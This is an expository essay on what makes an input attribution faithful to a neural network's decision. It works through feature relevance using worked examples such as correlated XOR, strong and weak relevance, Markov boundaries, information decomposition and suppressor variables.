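# What counts as a faithful input attribution for a neural network's decision

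## What an attribution says and what it must be true of

An input attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model in terms of the inputs behind it. For a photograph that a network labels as a bird, the attribution is usually a heat map over the pixels. For a loan application, it is a number next to each entry, such as income or length of credit history. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, doctors use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and lenders use them to meet a legal duty to give reasons. These uses require the attribution to be faithful, meaning true of the model's own behaviour. Researchers broadly agree on this loose requirement but not on how to make it exact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank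 the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Scores, decisions and explanations

Attribution treats a neural network as a function that takes a list of features and returns a number, the model's score. A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. The learned function is what the trained network computes on every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

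A simple rule turns the score into a decision. A lender's system might refuse an application when the predicted probability of default is above some threshold. A network that sorts images into classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. To explain that choice, one follows the score of the chosen class across other inputs, even where a different class would score highest. Otherwise, a change in the input could switch the class, and one would be comparing scores for different classes. The score can also change a lot without changing the decision. If the lender's threshold is 0.5, an application whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is still refused.

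Explanations of this kind take two forms. An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature mattered to the output. A rationale is a set of features identified as the ones that mattered, without scores. People often turn an attribution into a rationale by choosing a number of features to keep and taking the few with the highest scores.

### Where the scores come from

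Gradient methods measure how fast the model's score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a minimal example, the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂) whatever the input. Some variants multiply the gradient by the feature's value. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input.

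Local linear surrogates replace the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. The best-known method is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced to explain any classifier. LIME samples inputs near the one being explained, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the results. Features with large coefficients count as important. The method doesn't need access to the network's weights, but its coefficients are uncertain because they depend on which inputs are sampled. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty.

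Removal methods take features away and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods, including LIME, into this pattern. In its scheme, methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the observed changes into one number per feature. Removal is awkward because most networks need a value in every input position. Some methods insert a neutral value such as zero, some average over values from a distribution, and some train a separate model for each subset of features. A replacement rule specifies which values stand in for absent features. The simplest way to score features is to remove them one at a time. A popular alternative, the Shapley value, averages a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added.

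These procedures do not all measure the same quantity. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a small network on artificial data in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ had an average value of 2. The gradient method consistently gave X₂ a score close to 1, since one more unit of X₂ adds about one unit to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives X₂ an average score of about 2, which is how much it adds to the output compared with a value of zero. Both scores are correct, but the first measures sensitivity and the second measures a share of the output. Koenen and Wright attribute much of the disagreement between methods to differences like this. The disagreement is large. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods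 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Faithful to the model, plausible to a person

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a network detects disease from an irrelevant mark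 on the scan, a faithful heat map will highlight that mark and make no medical sense.

Adebayo and colleagues showed that an attribution map can look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and a picture of a junco, a small songbird, and applied Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The resulting map traced the bird. They then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no trained weight was left, and the map still traced the bird. Plain gradient maps did change. An edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network, produces a picture much like the Guided Backpropagation map. The map therefore shows the outlines in the photograph and is not evidence that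 the trained network relied on the bird.

It is less clear how much this experiment proves against the method in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that such comparisons have to eliminate confounding factors, and describes tasks designed so that guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work that maps can stay deceptively similar after randomisation because structure in the input survives it. These are good reasons not to treat the check as conclusive about a method, but they do not justify inferring that a map is right because it looks right. The problem also persists in newer methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier were randomised.

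Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful by how good it looks, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that evaluations should not compare explanations with human annotations of the right evidence, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Although every heat map would be false, users would soon do better with the system's help, because they would trust the model when the highlighted words looked sensible.

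In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined heat maps for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free, and that got only 57% of its test cases right. They still expect faithful explanations from it, because faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the learned model, not on the model's accuracy. In malignant cases, most of the maps for a specific diagnosis fell on the lesion. But when the researchers blocked out patches of the scans in the order of importance each method gave, the network's confidence fell at very different speeds, so checking whether the maps fell on the lesion would not have distinguished the methods.

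Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. That seems right, but we still have to specify what an explanation describes before we can judge how accurate it is.

### One list of scores, several claims

A small example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose a network has four features, each either 0 or 1, and computes

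f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

The network outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. It ignores x₄. The input to explain is (1,1,1,1), for which the output is 1, and the score and the decision are the same here.

Two possible attributions for this output are A = (1, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). Each score in A is how far the output falls when that feature goes to 0 and the others stay at 1. B gives x₂ and x₃ some credit for their joint effect. Either attribution can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, where the predicted fall for several features is the sum of their scores.

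| Features set to 0 | Actual fall in the output | Fall predicted by A | Fall predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correctly predicts the effect of each single change but is entirely wrong about changing x₂ and x₃ together. B is wrong about three of the single changes but closer on the pair. No list of four numbers can match every row, because the single changes require x₂ and x₃ to score 0 each, while the joint change requires their scores to add up to 1. Whether A is faithful therefore depends on which changes it has to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance: an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions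 to within the tolerance. It also requires the model's training to have covered the altered inputs. By the first requirement, A is faithful at any tolerance for single changes to 0, but fails once the family includes pairs, unless the tolerance is very large.

The same lists can also be read only as rankings. Both put x₁ first. A ties x₂ with x₄, which is fair if only the effects of single changes count but misleading if x₂'s part in the joint effect counts too. B ranks x₂ and x₃ above x₄, and its errors about the size of each change don't matter when only the order is used.

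A third reader may want only the set of features that mattered, but a set is ambiguous too. The set {x₁} is correct if it means that the output depends on x₁, because setting x₁ to 0 changes the output. It is wrong if it means that x₁ suffices for the output, because the input (1,0,0,1) has the same x₁ and gives 0. The set {x₁, x₂} does suffice, since the output is 1 whenever both are 1. But the output does not depend on each of them, because setting x₂ to 0 has no effect while x₃ stays at 1.

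Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so judging it requires knowing what an attribution is meant to show about the model. A list of scores or a set of features does not settle this by itself; it depends on how people use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues think this ambiguity is the main reason there are rival measures of faithfulness. On their account, the measures mostly test different claims, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

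An attribution is even more ambiguous when the model generates text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model produces its answer piece by piece and takes each piece as input for the next, so an attribution for "noir" can credit the earlier French words as well as the English sentence. That credit is right if we ask what helped the model predict its next word. But if we ask which English word accounts for "noir", the answer should be "black". Across 120 test questions put to another model, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. These figures don't show that the prompt hardly mattered, because they measure what helped the model predict each next word, not how far the prompt accounts for the answer.

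### Which inputs must an explanation cite?

For the four-input network there are several reasonable answers. One could cite x₁ alone, because it is the only feature whose change would by itself change the output, but x₁ is not enough to produce that output. One could cite x₁ and x₂, which do guarantee the output, but x₁ and x₃ guarantee it equally well, and the function gives no reason to prefer either pair. Citing x₁, x₂ and x₃ covers everything the function uses, but includes a feature that could have been 0 without any effect. Leaving out x₄ is easy only because we can see the formula; someone with only a table of data, in which x₄ might closely track the correct label, could reasonably think that x₄ matters.

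Choosing among these answers starts with deciding whether the explanation is about the correct label or the network trained to predict it. If it is about the network, the next question is which function the network computes on inputs unlike its training data, since the data may not determine this. One can define relevance only after that. A feature might count as relevant because it helps guarantee the output, because it can overturn the output, or because it earns a share of the score, which also requires a replacement rule. A test of the attribution has to follow the same choices, or it will test a different claim. If more than one criterion remains, the choice depends on who needs the explanation and what they will do with it.

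## Strong and weak relevance to a fixed target concept

Exact definitions of relevance come from research on feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a data table to give to a learning algorithm. Blum and Langley reviewed this research in *Selection of Relevant Features and Examples in Machine Learning* (1997). They wrote that definitions varied because researchers had answered the question "relevant to what?" in different ways. The simplest answer is the target concept, the function from inputs to correct labels that the algorithm has to learn. Blum and Langley define a feature as relevant to a target concept if two possible inputs differ only in that feature and have different labels.

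Suppose the target concept is the earlier four-feature function, x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). The inputs (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) differ only in x₂ and have the labels 1 and 0, so x₂ is relevant. Similar pairs exist for x₁ and x₃, but not for x₄. This kind of relevance is a property of the whole concept, not of any one output, so x₂ is relevant even though changing it at (1,1,1,1) doesn't change the label.

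Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the matching definition of irrelevance. A function f does not depend on a feature if some function of the other features equals f on every input. They point out that this definition does not depend on how often each input occurs. That is convenient for someone who has the formula for f, but someone who has only data may never see two inputs that differ in a single feature. Some combinations of values may never occur, and the data then contain no label for them. The usual solution is to define relevance by probabilities over the inputs that do occur.

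### Five features and four definitions

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, collected four definitions of relevance and applied them to one small example, which they called correlated XOR. The example has five features, X₁ to X₅, each 0 or 1. X₄ is always NOT X₂ and X₅ is always NOT X₃, so only eight of the 32 combinations are possible, and these are equally likely. The label is Y = X₁ XOR X₂, which equals 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1.

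| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since X₄ is the opposite of X₂, the label is also NOT (X₁ XOR X₄). The two formulas agree on all eight rows, so a network trained on these rows could compute either. Intuitively, X₁ is indispensable, we need one of X₂ and X₄ but not both, and X₃ and X₅ are useless. None of the four definitions gives this result.

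Almuallim and Dietterich proposed in 1991 that a feature is relevant if it appears in every Boolean formula that represents the concept. By this definition X₁ is relevant, but X₂ and X₄ are not, because the concept can be written with either one in place of the other. Yet discarding both would leave only X₁, X₃ and X₅, which together predict the label no better than chance.

John and colleagues took another definition from a remark by Gennari and co-workers (1989) that relevant features vary systematically with category membership. Formally, Xᵢ is relevant if learning its value can change the probability of some label:

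p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y).

Y is 1 in half the rows of the table. It is also 1 in half the rows where X₁ = 0, and the same is true for every value of every feature. So no feature is relevant, although together the features determine Y.

To repair this, one can ask whether a feature changes the joint probability of the label and all the other features. Write Sᵢ for the set of all features except Xᵢ, and sᵢ for a particular assignment of values to them. Then Xᵢ is relevant if, for some values,

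p(Y = y, Sᵢ = sᵢ | Xᵢ = xᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y, Sᵢ = sᵢ).

Now all five features are relevant, even X₃. Each row starts with probability 1/8, and learning that X₃ = 0 rules out four rows and raises the other four to 1/4. But most of what we learn this way doesn't serve our purpose. X₃ determines the value of X₅ but gives no information about Y.

The remaining definition keeps the other features fixed and looks only at the label. Xᵢ is relevant if, for some combination of values that can occur,

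p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

This gets X₃ and X₅ right. The other four features leave the probability that Y = 1 at one half, and adding X₁ determines Y, so X₁ is relevant. But X₂ and X₄ each add nothing once we know the other, so both again count as irrelevant.

| What makes a feature relevant | Relevant in correlated XOR | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| It appears in every formula for the concept | X₁ | X₂, X₃, X₄, X₅ |
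| It changes the probability of the label by itself | none | all |
| It changes the joint probability of the label and the other features | all | none |
| It changes the probability of the label when all the other features are known | X₁ | X₂, X₃, X₄, X₅ |

### Two degrees of relevance

John and colleagues concluded that relevance needs two degrees. They kept the last definition in the table and called it strong relevance. A feature Xᵢ is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but there is some subset S′ᵢ of the other features, and some values that can occur, for which

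p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ).

A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant. In correlated XOR, X₂ is weakly relevant because it adds information about Y to the subset {X₁}. If we know only that X₁ = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is one half, and learning that X₂ = 0 raises it to 1. The same argument works for X₄. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant because their values are independent of X₁, X₂ and the label, so they add no information to any subset. With X₁ as the only strongly relevant feature, this classification matches intuition.

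The definitions are easier to compare in the language of conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a set of features B if, once we know B, learning one of the variables doesn't change the probabilities for the other. A feature is then

- strongly relevant if it and the label are dependent given all the other features;
- weakly relevant if they are independent given all the other features, but dependent given some smaller set;
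- irrelevant if they are independent given every set of other features, including the empty set.

Many statistical methods test for only one of these independences, so a score of zero can mean different things. Raskutti and colleagues list correlation screening among the methods that test each feature by itself. They list knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial stand-in, among those that test for information beyond the other features. In correlated XOR, even a perfect method of the first kind would give every feature a zero, while a perfect method of the second kind would find X₁ but give both X₂ and X₃ a zero. Telling X₂ from X₃ requires looking at smaller sets of features. With five features, there are 16 sets to check for each one, and every added feature doubles that number.

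How many other features a feature needs to be informative is a separate question from whether it is dispensable. Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, calls a feature primary if it is informative alone and contextual if it is informative only in combination with others. When classifying spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary and the speaker's accent is contextual. Turney also records the sizes of the smallest and largest sets of other features with which a feature is informative. In correlated XOR, X₁ and X₂ are both contextual, but only X₁ is strongly relevant. The sizes for X₁ are 1 and 4, because it needs X₂ or X₄ and stays informative when we know all the other features. The sizes for X₂ are 1 and 3, because it needs X₁ and adds no information once we know X₄.

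John and colleagues describe a feature as strongly relevant if removing it reduces prediction accuracy. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, make this more precise using the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label from full knowledge of the distribution. They count a feature as strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the Bayes classifier perform worse.

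Defining relevance by performance differs slightly from defining it by probabilities. Suppose the only feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the label is 1 with probability 0.6 when the feature is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. The feature changes the probability of the label, so it is strongly relevant. But the best guess is 1 in both cases, so the classifier is right 75% of the time with or without the feature. The two definitions agree only if performance includes the quality of the predicted probabilities as well as how often the guess is right. Raskutti and colleagues avoid the problem by defining predictive irrelevance relative to a stated measure of error and a stated class of models.

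### A rule for what to cite

Blum and Langley's example shows what strong and weak relevance imply for choosing features. A learner sees five labelled examples, each with 30 features, and considers only disjunctions, such as x₁ OR x₁₂ OR x₂₅.

| Example | x₁ | x₂ to x₁₀ | x₁₁ to x₂₀ | x₂₁ to x₃₀ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | positive |
| 2 | 1 | all 1 | all 0 | all 0 | positive |
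| 3 | 0 | all 0 | all 1 | all 0 | positive |
| 4 | 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 1 | positive |
| 5 | 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 | negative |

Here the definitions apply to the sample, so only these five examples count. Examples 1 and 5 differ only in x₁ and have different labels, so x₁ is strongly relevant. No other feature changes by itself between two examples, so no other feature is strongly relevant. But if we delete x₁₂ to x₂₀, then examples 3 and 5 differ only in x₁₁, which makes x₁₁ weakly relevant. Features x₁₂ to x₃₀ are weakly relevant for the same reason.

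The features x₂ to x₁₀ are also weakly relevant, but for a weaker reason. If we keep x₂ and delete x₁ and x₃ to x₁₀, examples 1 and 5 become identical, but one is positive and the other negative. Example 2 still has x₂ = 1 and is positive. So when the other remaining features are 0, the share of positive labels is one half if x₂ = 0 and 1 if x₂ = 1.

Although 29 features are weakly relevant, three features are enough to determine all five labels: x₁, any one of x₁₁ to x₂₀, and any one of x₂₁ to x₃₀. No smaller set is enough, since each of examples 1, 3 and 4 must differ from example 5 on at least one feature in the set. The features x₂ to x₁₀ are never in such a set of three, because x₁ already distinguishes example 5 from every example that they do.

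These examples suggest that an explanation should cite every strongly relevant feature, no irrelevant features, and just enough weakly relevant features to determine the label. John and colleagues use these terms to describe FOCUS, an algorithm that goes through all subsets of features and picks the smallest one that determines the label. In correlated XOR, this rule allows {X₁, X₂} or {X₁, X₄}.

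The rule holds more generally for Markov boundaries. A set of features is a Markov boundary if the remaining features add no information about the label once the set is known, and if dropping any feature from the set would break this property. This property concerns the label across the whole distribution, whereas a sufficient set guarantees one decision of a model. Every Markov boundary contains every strongly relevant feature. If it left one out, that feature would add no information to the set, and so none to all the other features together, which contradicts strong relevance. A Markov boundary also contains no irrelevant features, because they never add information to any set and we could drop them.

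### More than one right answer

The rule doesn't determine which weakly relevant features to cite. In Blum and Langley's example, there are ten choices for the second feature and ten for the third, so 100 sets of three features satisfy the rule, and only x₁ is in all of them.

In general, the strongly relevant features are exactly the ones that every Markov boundary has in common. If a feature is not strongly relevant, the others contain everything it could add, so we can leave it out and trim the others down to a Markov boundary. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that there is only one Markov boundary if and only if the common features form a Markov boundary by themselves. Correlated XOR has more than one, because the only common feature is X₁, and X₁ alone leaves the label's probability at one half.

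If every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring, there is only one Markov boundary, and it consists of the strongly relevant features. Correlated XOR is ambiguous because 24 combinations of its feature values never occur.

Two correct sets can have no features in common. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) considers features that are shares of a whole and so always add up to 1. Suppose there are four, and the label depends only on X₁ + X₂. Since X₃ + X₄ = 1 − (X₁ + X₂), the other two features contain the same information. Both {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄} are therefore Markov boundaries, and citing either pair would be correct.

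The paper argues that such a case should be vanishingly rare in real data of this kind, because the label would have to depend on the same unweighted sum that appears in the constraint. That seems right for measured proportions, where an exact match would be a coincidence. But people also create exact dependences when they prepare data. John and colleagues mention the usual way of encoding an attribute such as colour for a network. If there are four possible colours, the network receives one feature for each, and exactly one of the four is 1. Each feature can be worked out from the other three, so none is strongly relevant.

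Suppose the label is whether an object is red. One Markov boundary contains only the feature for red. Another contains the features for the other three colours, since three zeros mean that the object is red. If we dropped any of the three, we couldn't tell red from the dropped colour. Preferring the smallest set gives the natural answer here, but it doesn't help in Blum and Langley's example, where all 100 sets have the same size.

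Copying a column has a similar effect. Turney points out that if we add an exact copy of a strongly relevant feature, both the feature and its copy become weakly relevant. Adding a copy of X₁ to correlated XOR would leave no strongly relevant feature, although the label would depend on the inputs just as before. So whether a feature is strongly relevant depends on what else is in the table, and someone who uses strong relevance to decide what an explanation must cite will get different answers as columns are added or removed.

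Any of several Markov boundaries will predict the label equally well. The choice matters when we explain a particular network, because its output may depend on X₂ and not on X₄.

### When the smallest set is a serial number

Preferring the smallest set can also lead to very poor predictions. John and colleagues imagine a table of patients that includes each person's US social security number. The medical columns are enough to determine the diagnosis, but the number alone also determines it for everyone in the table, because no two patients share a number. FOCUS would select only the number, and a learner given nothing else would do very badly on new patients.

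John and colleagues note that FOCUS would still choose the number if it were split into several binary features, as long as the diagnosis needed more features than the number took up. A nine-digit number fits into 30 binary features, so FOCUS would choose it over a set of 31 binary symptoms needed for the diagnosis.

The citation rule does not prevent this. Within the table, the social security number is weakly relevant because it determines the label by itself but adds nothing to the medical columns. No medical column is strongly relevant either, because the number already determines every diagnosis. With no strongly relevant features to include, the rule requires only enough weakly relevant ones, so the number alone satisfies it.

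The definitions assume a distribution p, but an algorithm that has only a table has to use the observed frequencies instead. If patient numbers have nothing to do with health across all the patients a hospital might treat, a patient's number doesn't help predict a new patient's diagnosis, even though it is relevant to the sample. Blum and Langley therefore define strong and weak relevance separately for a sample and for a distribution.

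Turney warns that random variation in a finite table is also likely to make every feature look slightly informative by itself, because observed frequencies almost never match exactly. He suggests ignoring differences below a small threshold, chosen to give a desired level of statistical significance. This filters out small accidental differences, but not the social security number, which predicts every label in the table perfectly. To recognise that problem, we need either data from new patients or knowledge of what the column means.

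### Redundancy in bits

Strong and weak relevance are yes-or-no properties, but we can also measure how much a feature contributes. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ],

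where the sum runs over all values of the three variables. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. So a feature is strongly relevant if its conditional mutual information with the label, given all the other features, is above zero. It is weakly relevant if that quantity is zero but the information given some smaller set is not.

| Feature in correlated XOR | Bits about Y by itself | Bits given all the other features | Most bits given any set |
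|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, argue that these quantities mix together different kinds of contribution. They use a framework called partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a label into four parts. Each source may have unique information that the other lacks. The two may also have shared information, which either one provides, and synergistic information, which appears only when we consider them together. If one source is a feature F and the other is the set R of remaining features, then

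I(F; Y) = unique information of F + shared information,

I(F; Y | R) = unique information of F + synergistic information.

The second equation shows that a strongly relevant feature has unique information, synergistic information, or both. X₁ in correlated XOR has only synergistic information. By itself it provides zero bits about the target, so its unique and shared parts are both zero, and the whole bit it adds to the other features is synergy. A feature can therefore be strongly relevant without being informative alone.

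Wollstadt and colleagues describe weak relevance as information that is fully redundant with the other features, or more precisely with some subset of them. The qualification matters in correlated XOR. X₂ contains no information about the target by itself and adds none to the full set of other features, so its unique, shared and synergistic parts are all zero relative to that set. The same is true of the useless X₃. The redundancy appears only once we know X₁, when X₂ and X₄ each provide the same one bit.

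A finer decomposition that treats each feature as a separate source can represent the fact that the pair X₁ and X₂ contains the same information as the pair X₁ and X₄. But the number of parts grows very fast with the number of features. Wollstadt and colleagues give 18 parts for three features, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, so even this toy problem would need thousands.

Redundancy about the label is also different from similarity between features. Two hospital reports with the same diagnosis but different billing codes are fully redundant about the diagnosis, though they are not copies. Features can also be closely correlated without being redundant. Wollstadt and colleagues simulated two classes of points in which the correlation between two inputs was about −0.9 within each class. The first input had a different average in each class, while the second had the same distribution in both.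 Most of the information about the class was unique to the first input, with little redundancy and some synergy between the two. Leaving a feature out of an explanation because it correlates with one already cited can therefore discard information.

Wollstadt and colleagues select features one at a time, each time adding the one with the most conditional information about the target given those already chosen. They stop when no remaining feature makes a statistically significant contribution, then remove any chosen feature that has become redundant. This avoids checking every subset, but it requires at least one feature to be informative by itself. In correlated XOR no feature is, so the method would stop with an empty set.

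The same difficulty appeared in tests of the method. On one standard benchmark, it found all the relevant features in 100 simulated data sets. On another, where nearly all the information was synergistic, it found only 3.5% of the relevant features. So the method's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

### Relevant features that a learner does better without

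So far the target concept has been fixed and the choice of learner has not mattered. Kohavi and John show that the features that matter to the concept can differ from those a particular learner should use. For example, if the concept is (X₁ AND X₂) OR X₃, with three binary features and all eight inputs equally likely, then all three features are strongly relevant. But a learner that can represent only conjunctions, such as X₁ AND X₃, does best using X₃ alone, which gives the right label for seven of the eight inputs. Adding either of the other features makes it less accurate.

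An irrelevant feature can also be useful to a learner. Kohavi and John's example is a linear classifier that adds up weighted features and predicts the positive class when the total is above zero. A feature that always equals 1 is irrelevant to any label because it never varies. But the weight on it lets the classifier shift its threshold away from zero, and without that feature the classifier may be unable to represent some concepts. Kohavi and John think such cases are rare in practice and that irrelevant features should generally be removed.

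Learning algorithms don't reliably leave out irrelevant or weakly relevant features, however. John and colleagues built a data set in which four features determine the label through (A₀ AND A₁) OR (B₀ AND B₁). They added a random feature and another that matches the label 75% of the time. The matching feature is only weakly relevant because it adds no information to the four that determine the label. But ID3, an algorithm that learns decision trees, put it at the top of its tree, where it affects every prediction, and used the random feature further down. A related algorithm, C4.5, had an error rate of 18.8% on this data set. The error fell to zero when John and colleagues removed features one at a time, based on how well C4.5 did without them.

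Kohavi and John report a similar result for C4.5 on Monk1, an artificial problem with three irrelevant features. The tree it learned had 15 decision points, five of which tested irrelevant features. The tree's error rate was 24.3%, compared with 11.1% when C4.5 received only the relevant features. The citation rule would exclude the three irrelevant features from any explanation of the correct label, but a faithful explanation of this tree's decisions would sometimes have to cite them.

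## Deciding whether the label or the trained model is being explained

For any trained network, as for the Monk1 tree, we must choose whether to explain the correct label or the model. The network is itself a function from inputs to outputs, and the features relevant to that function often differ from those relevant to the target concept.

### Relevance to a function that one can query

Under Blum and Langley's simplest definition of relevance, a feature is relevant if changing it alone can change the output. They remarked that this definition is useful when the function is a real object that we can query at inputs we choose. A trained network is such an object. In correlated XOR, where X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, no two rows of the table differ in X₂ alone, but we can give a network an input in which both are 0. If the network computes X₁ XOR X₂, changing X₂ alone always changes the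 output, and changing X₄ alone never does. So X₂ is relevant to this network and X₄ is not, although either one, together with X₁, determines the label.

With thousands of inputs, the definition is no longer useful for selecting among them, because it makes nearly all of them relevant. Take a simple image classifier that adds up 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs 1 when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a corner pixel, with values from 0 to 1, has a weight of only 0.001. We can set the other pixels so that the total is 0.0005 below the threshold when the corner pixel is 0. Raising the corner pixel to 1 then changes the output, so the pixel is relevant. The same argument works for any pixel with a nonzero weight, and ordinary training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero. Deep networks are not linear, but in a densely connected one nearly every pixel has some small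 effect on the score, and some image has a score close enough to the threshold for that effect to change the output.

Even if we consider only the photograph we want to explain, checking whether changing a single pixel has any effect doesn't tell us much. Changing one pixel almost always changes the score slightly but usually doesn't change the decision, so nearly every pixel counts as relevant to the score and hardly any to the decision. To get a useful answer, we have to measure how large the effects are or change several features together.

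### Features that only one explanation should cite

An explanation of a model sometimes has to cite something irrelevant to the concept. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains* describes a well-known image classifier that focused on a source tag found in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it into a picture of a car, the answer changed from car to horse. An explanation of this classifier that left out the tag would hide the fault, even though the tag has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse.

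The opposite error is to cite something that matters to the concept but not to the model. Suppose a disease is present when a patient has either a rash or both a fever and a cough, but a model has learned to look only for the rash. The model is right for seven of the eight possible combinations of symptoms. It is wrong when a patient has a fever and a cough but no rash, because it calls that patient healthy. Fever and cough explain why the correct diagnosis is disease, but the model's output depends only on the missing rash. A doctor who saw fever and cough highlighted would wrongly assume that the model had taken them into account.

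The source tag is irrelevant to the concept of a horse, but in that collection of pictures it makes the label "horse" more likely. A statistical definition would therefore count the tag as relevant to the label, and Haufe uses relevance to the label in this sense.

### A feature that helps without being informative

The hardest cases are features that carry no information about the label by themselves but that a good model needs. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 equally often, and n is random noise, independent of y, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model receives two features:

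x₁ = y + n,

x₂ = n.

The best prediction of y from x₁ alone is the sign of x₁. This is right about 84% of the time and fails when the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite to the label. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so a model that computes the difference is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because it helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

The feature x₂ is independent of the label, since it consists only of noise. It is nevertheless strongly relevant in John and colleagues' sense, because it adds information to x₁. If x₁ = 0.5, the probability that y = +1 is

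1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

Learning that x₂ = −0.5 raises this to 1, and learning that x₂ = 1.5 lowers it to 0. The rule of citing every strongly relevant feature therefore requires citing x₂ even when we are explaining the label.

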